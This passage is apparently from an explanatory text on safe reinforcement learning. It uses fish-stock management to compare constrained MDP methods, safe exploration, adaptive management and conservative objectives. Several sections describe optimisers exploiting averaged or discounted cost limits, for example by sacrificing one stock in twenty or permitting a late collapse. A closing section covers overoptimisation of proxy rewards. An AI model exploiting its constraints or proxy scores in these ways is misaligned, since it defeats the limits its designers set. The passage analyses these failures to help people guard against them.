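where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the fine per unit of cost. A designer who knew the right fine could use ordinary reinforcement learning and subtract λ times the cost from each reward. In the slow stock, a fine of about 1.9 per step makes the agent indifferent. With a smaller fine it catches the last 200 tonnes, and with a larger one it leaves them. Designers rarely know this number in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy:

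1. The agent follows its current policy for a while, and the algorithm measures the average cost.
2. The algorithm adds a fraction α of the violation to the fine: λ becomes λ + α(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative.
3. It adjusts the policy to earn more reward after the fine.
4. It repeats these steps until the cost settles at or below the limit.

The fine reacts late because it depends on the sum of past violations. As an invented example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and α is 0.05. With no fine, each training update raises the cost by 4 as the agent learns to earn more reward. A fine of 1 cancels this rise, and a fine of 2 lowers the cost by 4 per update.

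| Update | Cost | Fine after the update | Cost if the fine also reacts to the current violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 0.20 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 0.56 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 1.01 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 33.9 | 1.45 | 29.3 |
| 6 | 32.1 | 1.81 | 27.7 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 2.00 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 24.9 | 2.00 | 25.1 |
| 9 | 20.9 | 1.79 | 24.4 |

The fine reaches its correct level of 1 just as the cost peaks, 36% above the limit. The fine keeps growing while the cost exceeds 25, so it reaches twice that level. The cost then drops far below the limit, the fine shrinks, and the cycle starts again after about 14 updates. The cost averages almost exactly 25 over a cycle, but a stock that collapsed during the peak would not recover when the cost fell.

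Stooke and colleagues saw such cycles in their experiments, including one with a simulated walking robot whose cost swung up and down throughout training. Researchers have proved that the Lagrangian method eventually reaches an optimal policy within the limit, but Stooke and colleagues point out that these proofs require the fine to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may break the limit many times before the fine takes full effect. Their remedy, borrowed from industrial controllers, adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. The last column of the table shows the result of adding only the first term, at 0.1 per unit of violation. The peak falls from 34.0 to 30.6, and the cycle dies out.

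Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate the disturbances caused by noise and policy changes, and adjust the fine to compensate. They also start training with a cost budget equal to whatever the untrained agent incurs, then shrink it smoothly to the real limit, d. This avoids the large early corrections that cause overshoot, but it is the opposite of a buffer, because the enforced limit is looser than d for much of training. That does no harm in a simulator, but an agent learning on real users or a real fishery would do the most damage early in training, when the limit is loosest.

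Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits expected cost without a penalty term. At each update, the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one, for which it can bound the change in expected cost. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those the bound places within the limit, and takes a smaller step if that policy fails a check. Stooke and colleagues say this nearly guarantees that the policy meets the limit at every update, not only at the end of training. They add that the check is slow and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a 2019 comparison.

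### How a collapse can stay within the limit

Even an algorithm that satisfies the constraint perfectly may leave a stock unprotected, because the constraint covers only an average. Suppose an agent manages 20 stocks and the constraint allows them to be below their limits 5% of the time, on average. The average is 5% if every stock falls below its limit in one year out of 20 and then recovers, but also if one stock collapses permanently at the start and the other 19 never fall below their limits.

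An optimiser is likely to exploit this. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than one without random choices. With one constraint, the policy can involve choosing randomly between two actions in a single state. In the slow stock, the agent could catch all 1,000 tonnes with a probability of 5% and 800 tonnes otherwise. This raises its expected earnings from 816 to about 825, a gain of 1%, in return for a 5% chance of destroying the stock. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make the same complaint more generally in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, where they argue that an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

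Fisheries have a version of this problem too, because ICES caps fishing so that a simulated stock has at most a 5% chance of being below its limit in any one year. If one simulated stock in 20 collapsed early and never recovered, the risk in each later year would still be 5%, and the rule would still allow that fishing rate. This is less likely in models without depensation, where stocks normally recover when fishing is light enough, but it could happen in a model with depensation.

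Discounting creates a different gap by giving little weight to a late collapse. If a stock is certain to collapse at step 300 and never recover, its cost is 0 before that step and 1 in every step after it. On the scale from 0 to 1, the discounted cost is γ³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 at γ = 0.99 and so falls within a limit of 0.05. With ten-minute steps, the agent could destroy the resource after about two days without breaking the constraint. Raising γ to 0.999 only delays the permitted collapse to about three weeks. The agent with the slow stock gains about 9 units of reward whether it catches the last 200 tonnes at step 300 or tosses the coin at the start, so it has no reason to prefer either.

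This gap especially affects slow resources because overuse takes time to show, and discounting has shrunk the cost by the time the stock crosses its limit. A designer can close the gap by limiting the undiscounted average cost over all steps, since a permanent collapse then has an average cost of 1 whenever it happens. Averaging over time does not help with a stock that collapses in one run out of 20.

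### Limits on the worst runs

Several alternatives restrict how costs vary between runs. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run, for instance by requiring that at most 1% of runs have a cost above 0.06. A quantile constraint sets the same limit by capping the 99th percentile of the cost at 0.06. Conditional value at risk is the average cost in the worst runs, such as the worst 5%, so it also reflects how bad those runs are.

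| What happens to the stocks | Average discounted cost | Average in the worst 5% of runs | Stocks lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is below its limit in one step out of 20 | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | none |
| One in 20 collapses at the start | about 0.05 | about 1 | 5% |
| All collapse at step 300 | 0.049 | 0.049 | all |

The chance constraint and conditional value at risk both rule out the policy that sacrifices one stock in 20, but they allow the policy that destroys every stock at step 300, because every run then has the same low discounted cost. To guard against late disasters as well as rare ones, a designer also has to stop discounting the cost.

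A designer could still choose a bad probability. A rule that at most 5% of stocks may collapse would permit the loss of one in 20, just as the constraint on the average does. But the designer would at least have to state the risk of collapse openly, as managers do when they choose the risk behind a buffered limit.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalise only the cost above a run's budget, so a low-cost run cannot offset a high-cost one. They tested this on CarGoal1, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards. When they limited only the average cost, it ended up slightly below the budget, but many runs exceeded the budget and some reached more than twice that amount. Penalising the excess instead reduced it almost to zero, with a fairly small loss of reward.

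The agent needs to know how much of its budget it has already used, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires add a running total of past costs and rewards to the state. (They call this total the "stock", a term unrelated to fish stocks.) The designer can then change the budget after training, since it is one of the policy's inputs. A fisheries manager could use such a feature to compare levels of risk without asking scientists to redo their analysis.

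The running total also explains the collapse at step 300. Because later costs count for less, the algorithm divides the total by γ at each step, so an unused allowance grows by about 1% a step. On the unscaled measure, a limit of 0.05 is an allowance of 5, and a permanent collapse costs 100. After 300 steps without a violation, the allowance has grown to 102, which is enough to permit the collapse. In a fishery, a long safe period does not make a later collapse more acceptable.

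### Limits on every state

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to any limit on a total. A car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, and a safe average distance does not undo a collision. They define safety as never leaving a set of safe states. One controller pursues the task while an emergency controller maximises the long-run chance of staying in that set. This is a demanding standard, since a policy with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps.

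In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) give every state a safety margin, which is negative in forbidden states. Their algorithm estimates the smallest margin the agent will encounter later under the worst possible disturbances. It uses this estimate to cap the value of each action, so a large reward cannot make up for a later violation. The algorithm also uses discounting, and the safe region they define is exact only as γ approaches 1.

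A limit on every state closes both gaps in principle, because a single collapse counts as a failure whenever it happens and however rare it is. But such a limit may be impossible to satisfy. In 2025, ICES estimated a 39% chance that mackerel would be below its limit in 2027 even if nobody fished, so no policy could guarantee a safe state.

Rao and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that are allowed from those in which the agent can stay safe whatever happens. A stock of 205 tonnes is above a limit of 200, but one bad year could push it below even without fishing. To be sure of never crossing the limit, the agent has to stop fishing while the stock is still well above it. This distance is a buffer against bad years, but it doesn't protect against inaccurate surveys, because the method assumes that the agent knows which state it is in.

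Another approach learns a separate penalty for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the neural network that stores these penalties makes the oscillations worse, partly because it also penalises safe states near a hazard. This also creates a margin around the hazard, but nobody chose its width. The paper's method adds an immediate response to violations, which steadies the penalties.

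### Where a buffer would fit

Measurement error can enter a constrained MDP through the estimate of the cost, the model of the resource, or the reading of the resource's current state. A margin on one does not protect against errors in the others.

Designers measure the cost in a limited number of runs, so a policy may look safe by luck. Constraint tightening allows for this by enforcing a limit below d. Suppose d is 0.05 and the designer averages the cost over 100 runs, with a standard error of 0.02. To keep the chance of accepting a policy whose true cost is exactly 0.05 to about 5%, the designer can accept only policies with a measured cost of at most 0.05 − 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.017. Stooke and colleagues mention only in passing that a constraint may include a safety margin. Achiam's algorithm comes closer to using one, because it keeps an upper bound on the cost within the limit.

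Robust constrained MDPs allow for a wrong model by requiring the agent to respect the limit under every model in a set that the designer considers plausible. If r in the slow stock could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.001, an agent holding the stock at 200 tonnes may take only 0.08 tonnes a step instead of 0.16, because the stock replaces only 0.08 tonnes at the lowest growth rate. The set could also include different values for the limit itself, which the fisheries formula treats as known. However, the agent always plans for the worst model in the set, so one extreme model can determine everything it does.

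Neither margin helps if the agent misestimates the stock. Bpa, the buffered limit that ICES uses, addresses this error and most closely resembles constraint tightening applied to the state. With the estimation error assumed earlier (σ = 0.20), the designer would impose a cost whenever the estimated stock is below 278 tonnes, instead of 200. The impatient agent still settles on the threshold, but if it holds the estimate at 278, the real stock has about a 5% chance of being below 200, compared with 50% if it holds the estimate at 200. Its earnings fall from 816 to about 742, or 9%. Subtracting a margin from d would not have the same effect, because an agent that mistakes 150 tonnes for 210 records no cost and so satisfies even a limit of zero.

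The sloped harvest rule, which gradually cuts the fishing rate as a stock declines, most resembles a budget carried in the state. Both make the agent more careful as it nears the limit, instead of stopping it suddenly there. However, the harvest rule responds to the current estimate of the stock, while the budget responds to past violations, and a stock can shrink for a long time before the first violation. Fisheries managers also agree on their slope in advance, whereas the agent learns its own. To reproduce the fisheries rule, a designer would have to specify how a cap on the agent's action depends on the estimated stock.

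### Benchmark results

Researchers usually compare these methods on Safety Gym or its successor, Safety Gymnasium, which are collections of tasks for simulated robots. A robot incurs costs by touching hazards in the navigation tasks and by moving too fast in the velocity tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with other methods, theirs cut the rate of violations by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%, with competitive rewards. A 74% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of episodes to about 10%, or from 4% to about 1%, so the absolute rate is needed to judge whether an agent is safe enough to use. Rao and colleagues report that their trained policy had near-zero violations in tests with hostile disturbances, but this result does not include violations during training.

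Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared their agent with earlier methods on 22 tasks. Within statistical error, it earned at least as much reward as every baseline on the six velocity tasks, and it earned far more on all 16 navigation tasks. On CarGoal1, with an average cost budget of 25, the best earlier agent that used a model of its environment had a return of about 29, and the best without a model had about 22. They also note that several earlier attempts to enforce stricter limits had improved scores even when the benchmark evaluated only the average cost. Caution therefore need not reduce reward as much as the slow-stock example suggests.

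These tasks are a weak test for agents that use resources that recover slowly. A simulated car can drive on after it hits a hazard, and the next episode starts afresh. Damage does not build up, and hazards do not grow because the car touched them earlier. A policy that let one fish stock in 20 collapse would score no worse on such a benchmark than one that made many small mistakes.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves the penalty from training to deployment, where the algorithm raises or lowers it from one episode to the next to keep the agent within its budget. To cap the penalty, the designers tested eight fixed values on each task and chose the highest one up to which the agent still earned more than 75% of what it earned without a penalty. The resulting caps ranged from 1 in a simple task called DarkRoom to 30 for a simulated ant, so a suitable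 penalty for one task is a poor guide to the next. Such a cap also limits how much reward the agent will give up for safety, however bad the violations are. On average, the penalty peaked within three episodes on the robot tasks, but only around the tenth in DarkRoom. Because the algorithm learns how large the penalty has to be from the costs the agent incurs, a fish stock that does not recover may be lost the first time the agent incurs one, before the algorithm can adjust.

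## Learning where the limit lies without crossing it

The surest way to find a limit is to cross it. ICES often sets a stock's limit at the lowest level from which the stock has recovered, so fishing must first have reduced the stock to that level. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, thought it lucky that most fisheries had already gone through a period of obvious overexploitation, because it gave scientists data on a wide range of stock sizes. A manager who has always kept a stock healthy lacks data from near the limit, as does a learning agent that starts with a generous safety margin.

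As the example stock gets larger, its yearly growth per tonne falls in a straight line. Suppose random variation shifts this growth rate by about 0.1 a year, and a manager wants to estimate the rate at 200 tonnes, where the true figure is 0.32. Twenty years of data from a stock that is typically about 20 tonnes above or below 500 would give a margin of error of ±0.66, which is too wide to be useful. Ten years at 700 tonnes and ten at 300 would narrow the margin to ±0.08. The stock grows by 84 tonnes a year at both levels, so this experiment gives up 16% of the maximum catch and never takes the stock below its limit of 200 tonnes. But the estimate is reliable only if the line stays straight below 300 tonnes. With depensation the line bends, and data from above the bend would not show this.

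### Fishing in order to learn

Walters and Hilborn proposed choosing harvests partly for the information they would provide. They warned that a manager who treats the best estimate as the truth may settle at a stock size that is not the most productive and provides too little information to reveal the mistake. Their calculation includes the manager's uncertainty in the state, alongside the number of fish. A catch then provides both fish now and data that allow better decisions later.

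The results favoured experimenting only under limited conditions. In a new fishery, heavy fishing reveals the most about how fast a small stock grows, but it was the best plan only when the stock already looked very productive. For a stock that had been small for years, letting more fish spawn as an experiment was worthwhile only at intermediate levels of uncertainty. Walters and Hilborn recommended such an experiment for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River, where the data could not show whether large numbers of spawners would reduce the number of young or leave it unchanged. This experiment moves the stock away from its lower limit, so it is fairly safe, but it cannot show where that limit is.

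The approach became known as adaptive management, which Rist's *Adaptive management* defines as managing a resource in a way that deliberately increases knowledge and reduces uncertainty. Sainsbury's *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (1991) examines a case on Australia's Northwest Shelf. Between the early 1960s and 1983, emperors and snappers, which fishers in a new trap fishery wanted to catch, fell from 40–60% of the fish by weight to about 10%, while threadfin bream and lizardfish increased. Trawling might have caused this shift by changing the balance between species or by destroying the sponges and corals on the seabed. The existing data fitted several explanations, and each could require different management.

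Sainsbury simulated experiments of different lengths and found that those lasting about 5 to 15 years had a higher expected value than carrying on as before. Shorter experiments provided too little information to be worth their cost, and longer ones often cost more than the extra knowledge was worth. These results come from models of the fishery, so they show that an experiment can be worth running, but not that this one turned out to be worth its cost.

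Few managers have run the experiments that adaptive management calls for. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts to apply adaptive management to fisheries and other environmental problems, and judged most of them failures because nobody ran the experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, add that many projects promoted as adaptive management lack its essential features. A legal duty to experiment may not help either. California's law on marine protected areas required an adaptive approach, but Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, found little commitment to the monitoring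 that would show which areas work.

Some of these obstacles don't apply to a software agent, which can log everything and report uncertainty without reluctance. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) objects that field experiments can support strong conclusions but may produce them too late to be useful, and software does not remove this problem.

### Expanding from states known to be safe

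Researchers in reinforcement learning call their version of this problem safe exploration. Ordinary exploration algorithms favour states the agent has rarely visited. They usually assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the stricter definition for Markov chains, which also excludes getting trapped in a cycle.) Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems break this assumption; a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again.

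They therefore defined safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever someone ends the experiment, the agent can still get back to its home state with probability at least δ. Checking this exactly is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can calculate.

In a simulation, a rover explored two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. With no return condition, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 units with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but more caution than that reduced how much it learned. Somebody has to choose δ, just as somebody has to choose the risk behind a buffered limit.

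Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added a safety measure whose values the agent has to discover. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a few states that the designer knows to be safe and repeats these steps:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for the safety measure in each state, using a statistical model that assumes similar states have similar values.
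2. It classifies a new state s as safe if a state s′ that is already in the safe set satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l(s′) is the lower end of the interval at s′, d is the distance between the two states, L is the fastest rate at which the measure can change, and h is the safety threshold.
3. It keeps only the states that the agent can reach from the safe set, and from which it can return without leaving safe states.
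4. It sends the agent to the most uncertain of the remaining states that could enlarge the safe set, takes a measurement there, and updates the intervals.

An agent can apply the same rule to the example stock. Suppose a stock size counts as safe if the stock grows by at least 50 tonnes a year, which is true down to 146 tonnes. Measurements of growth are accurate to within 10 tonnes, and growth changes by at most 0.4 tonnes for each tonne of stock. At 500 tonnes, the agent measures growth of 100, so the lower bound is 90, and it can reduce the stock by (90 − 50)/0.4, or 100 tonnes. At 400 tonnes, growth is 96, which allows a reduction of 90 tonnes, to 310. The next steps lead to 246 and 211. The steps keep shrinking, and the stock never falls below about 184 tonnes. The agent has thus found a buffered limit 37 tonnes above the real one without crossing the real one. If repeated measurements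 narrow the error to 5 tonnes, the agent can reduce the stock to about 165.

SafeMDP's own test also used Martian terrain. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but Turchetta and colleagues set the safety threshold at 25°, choosing the 5° buffer by judgement. The algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and one without the safety threshold drove the rover over the edge of the crater.

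The guarantee requires the designer to know L and the agent to know which state each action leads to. No fisheries manager knows what state each action will lead to. The proof also requires very wide confidence intervals, but in the test Turchetta and colleagues used an interval that reached about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate, slightly less cautious than the 1.645 in the ICES formula.

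### Falling back, sampling and shielding

SafeMDP needs a finite list of states. More recent methods work for robots with continuous movements, but they require other prior knowledge. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy that already stays within the cost limit. Before each new action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

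Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in simulators that differed from the test environment, then let the agent learn in five tasks. In all five, its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. On a real remote-controlled race car, the agent earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, also without exceeding the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the cautious policy is safe under every model the designer considers plausible. For a fishery, the obvious cautious policy is to stop fishing. That works for a healthy stock, but a depleted one, such as mackerel in 2025, may have no safe policy.

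Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample several possible models of the environment and accept only policies that satisfy the cost limit in every one. They also tighten the limit, because even the best sampled model will differ a little from reality. In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. Using the average model also led to higher collision costs on a race car. Fisheries managers make the same mistake when they set a quota from a single best estimate.

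This method, too, needs a safe policy to start from, and it can miss a better policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones. In theory it may need very many sampled models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

A shield is a filter between the agent and the environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Most shields need to know the probability of each outcome. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a range for each probability from samples. Their shield allows only choices that keep the risk of breaking a safety rule acceptable under the worst probabilities in those ranges. In tests on three simulated environments, including a Pac-Man game, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built on single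 best estimates often missed it when data were limited. But each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to detect rare violations.

The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. A fishery provides only one sample a year. If a stock is fished at the same level for 20 years and never collapses, the formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use still allows for a yearly chance of collapse of up to 17%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take almost 370 years without a collapse. No number of such years can prove that collapse is impossible, unless the designer assumes that anything that can happen has at least some minimum probability. A simulator can supply the missing samples, but the shield then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

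### Damage that arrives after the visit

All these methods learn from what the agent observes in or soon after a visit, which works for a crater. But overfishing can take years to show. Suppose young fish join the example stock five years after they hatch, so each year's growth depends on the size of the stock five years earlier. An agent that follows the SafeMDP rule from 500 tonnes now behaves very differently:

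| Year | Stock without a delay (tonnes) | Measured growth (tonnes) | Stock with a five-year delay (tonnes) | Measured growth (tonnes) | Growth five years later (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 96 | 400 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 310 | 86 | 300 | 100 | 84 |
| 4 | 246 | 74 | 200 | 100 | 64 |
| 5 | 211 | 66 | 100 | 100 | 36 |

With the delay, every stock size looks equally safe, because the fish joining the stock hatched when it was still at 500 tonnes. By year 5 the stock is far below the real boundary of 146 tonnes. If the agent then takes the 100 tonnes a year that the stock seems to produce, growth first drops in year 7, and the fish run out in year 10. More accurate surveys would only have made the agent more confident in the wrong estimate.

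One remedy is to include past measurements in the state. For the race car, whose controls respond with a short delay, Vignola and colleagues gave the agent its last five measurements. At 60 measurements a second, these cover less than a tenth of a second. An agent that acts every ten minutes would need more than 4,000 to cover a month. Even a long record helps only if the agent has already seen the effects of such a delay or someone has built the delay into its model.

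Otherwise the agent has to wait at each stock size before going lower. If it waits five years each time, testing the five levels in the table takes 25 years. Sainsbury found that experiments longer than 15 years often cost more than they gained, although the right length will differ between fisheries.

Episodes also hide delayed damage because SOOPER and the sampling method both assume that someone resets the environment after each one. Harm that would appear after the reset never counts as a cost. Longer episodes would count more of this harm, but in the sampling method the margin on the cost limit grows with the square of the episode's length. If the starting policy has a fixed amount of slack, an episode ten times as long requires a sampled model that matches reality a hundred times more closely. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both name learning without resets as an open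 problem.

### How long a return may take

SafeMDP accepts a state if a safe way back exists, however long it is. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise require only that the agent can return eventually. The collapse of northern cod would count as safe by that standard because the commercial fishery eventually reopened, even though that took 32 years.

For a slow stock, the return condition needs a deadline. Moldovan and Abbeel mention in their discussion that their method could include one, but they did not test it. In the logistic model without a delay, the deadline largely decides how far down the agent may go. These are the smallest stocks that can get back to 500 tonnes in time if all fishing stops:

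| Deadline | Smallest stock that meets it (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2 years | about 317 |
| 4 years | about 184 |
| 6 years | about 100 |
| 10 years | about 28 |
| None | any stock above zero |

The right deadline depends on how long people can do without the resource. A fishing town that can survive four years without a catch needs a limit close to the 200 tonnes used in earlier examples. The calculation also assumes that no bad years occur and that all fleets stop fishing. Recovery takes longer if either assumption is wrong, and fleets did keep fishing when ICES advised zero catch for whiting. A designer should therefore calculate the recovery time from the rules that people will probably follow rather than from a perfect closure.

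Moldovan and Abbeel show that no list of forbidden states and actions can fully define safety, because an action that is harmless once in a given state may be disastrous if the agent keeps repeating it there. In a fishery with delayed growth, one year of heavy catches at 500 tonnes does little harm, but several in a row reduce the generations that the stock will depend on later. An agent that sees only the current stock cannot tell these two situations apart.

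### When the limit moves

SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set. It keeps the overlap of all the confidence intervals it has calculated for a state, so the resulting interval can only get narrower. This makes sense for rock but not for fish stocks, whose ability to recover can change. Celtic Sea whiting, for example, may no longer be able to recover from the stock level used to set its limit.

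In 1975, Walters and Hilborn described two ways to keep a manager from becoming completely certain, so that new evidence can still change the estimate. One is to give older data less weight, for instance by counting each observation as worth 90% of the next one. A ten-year-old observation then has about 35% of the weight of a new one, and all the data together never count for more than ten new observations. The other is to add some uncertainty every year, to reflect how fast the stock's growth or carrying capacity might be changing.

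The second remedy would make the buffer grow with time. Suppose the limit of 200 tonnes drifts at random by about 10% a year. Four years after the last good test, the error in the limit is about 20%. Combined with a survey error of the same size, this raises the buffered limit from 278 tonnes to about 320. After nine years it is about 360. As the agent stays further from the limit, it learns even less about where the limit now is. Someone eventually has to test the limit again or accept the smaller catch.

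Retesting is less dangerous when a resource comes in separate parts. A manager of Alberta's walleye lakes could fish one lake hard and leave the others alone, which wouldn't be possible with a single large stock of mackerel. The test lake might still collapse, and its fish may not respond as those in the other lakes would.

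## Conservative objectives and aiming below the maximum

A designer who can't locate a limit precisely can still stop an agent from pursuing the highest estimated reward. A conservative objective does this by building caution into the quantity the agent maximises. It can account for the agent's uncertainty, limit how hard the agent optimises, or penalise actions that reduce what anyone can do later.

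### Caution about estimates

An agent that learns only from past records tends to overrate actions that the records barely cover. An estimate from two or three cases can be far too high by luck, and a maximiser picks whichever estimate is highest. Pessimistic offline learning subtracts a margin for uncertainty and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − c × u(s, a)

A cautious agent chooses the action with the highest score Q(s, a) − c·u(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is the standard error of that estimate, and c sets the degree of caution. Suppose a fleet estimates from its records a catch of 95 tonnes, with a standard error of 3, at a harvest rate it has used for years, and 110 tonnes, with a standard error of 20, at a much higher rate it tried briefly. With c at 1.645, the scores are 90 and 77, so the agent keeps the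 familiar rate.

The buffered limit, Bpa, works the same way. A stock estimate S is above Bpa exactly when S × exp(−1.645σ), a deliberately low estimate, is above Blim.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting estimate of people's preferences can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the right behaviour. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers, by training it to give those answers low scores while still fitting the recorded preferences.

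Pessimism works poorly when the data contain few examples of good behaviour. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from fixed records to reach a chosen reward at a chosen cost. Its bound on the error is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the share of recorded runs that achieved that combination. If the share drops from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. A pessimistic agent also favours whatever the records cover well, so an agent that learns from the records of a fleet that has always overfished will favour overfishing.

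### Caution about optimisation

A precise estimate doesn't help if the score itself is wrong. Designers often train agents on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the highest proxy score may belong to a bad action. Quantilisation avoids picking the top action. It ranks everything a trusted reference policy might do, keeps the best-scoring share q, and chooses at random within it. Leaving aside ties, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comes down to

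probability of action a = P(a)/q if a is in the top share q, and 0 otherwise

where P(a) is the action's probability under the reference policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably fine, whereas a determined search by a faulty measure could turn up only bad apples.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. The reference policy gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a maximiser always gives the bad answer. A quantiliser would do as follows:

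| Share kept, q | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 (the reference policy) | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 (always the top score) | 0.40 |

Some optimisation improves the answers, but at a q of 0.05 they are already worse than with none.

A more common method penalises the agent for leaving the reference policy:

maximise E[proxy reward] − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference π₀. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π makes choices that π₀ would rarely make. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the reference. A fishery manager who sets the fishing rate below the MSY rate shows the same kind of caution, deliberately choosing less than what appears best.

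### Caution about impact

Attainable utility preservation, the subject of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalises an agent for changing what it could still achieve on goals other than its own. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the objective, with one common choice of scale, as

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

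Here Qᵢ is the most the agent could later achieve on auxiliary goal i, a₀ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the example stock, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to have as many fish as possible in five years. Starting from 500 tonnes:

| Catch this year (tonnes) | Most fish possible in five years (tonnes) | Share lost | Score at λ = 500 | Score at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
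| 0 | 900 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 849 | 6% | 72 | 43 |
| 400 | 530 | 41% | 194 | −12 |
| 600 | 0 | 100% | 100 | −400 |

The penalty per tonne rises with the catch because a small stock takes longer to recover. But with λ at 500, the best of these choices still reduces the stock to its limit of 200 tonnes. Overman and Bayati criticise the original method for lacking a principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety.

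The designer must also choose the auxiliary goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in their simulations. A random goal would protect a fish stock only if losing the fish made that goal harder to reach.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that the agent's incentives also depend on what the penalty compares its actions with. The paper favours comparing them with doing nothing at the current step. This avoids several bad incentives, but the penalty then ignores past depletion and gives the agent no reason to rebuild a stock. Attainable utility preservation would even discourage restocking, because it penalises gains as well as losses.

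### When a higher score means worse results

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when an agent is optimised too strongly against a proxy. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is chosen.

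With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

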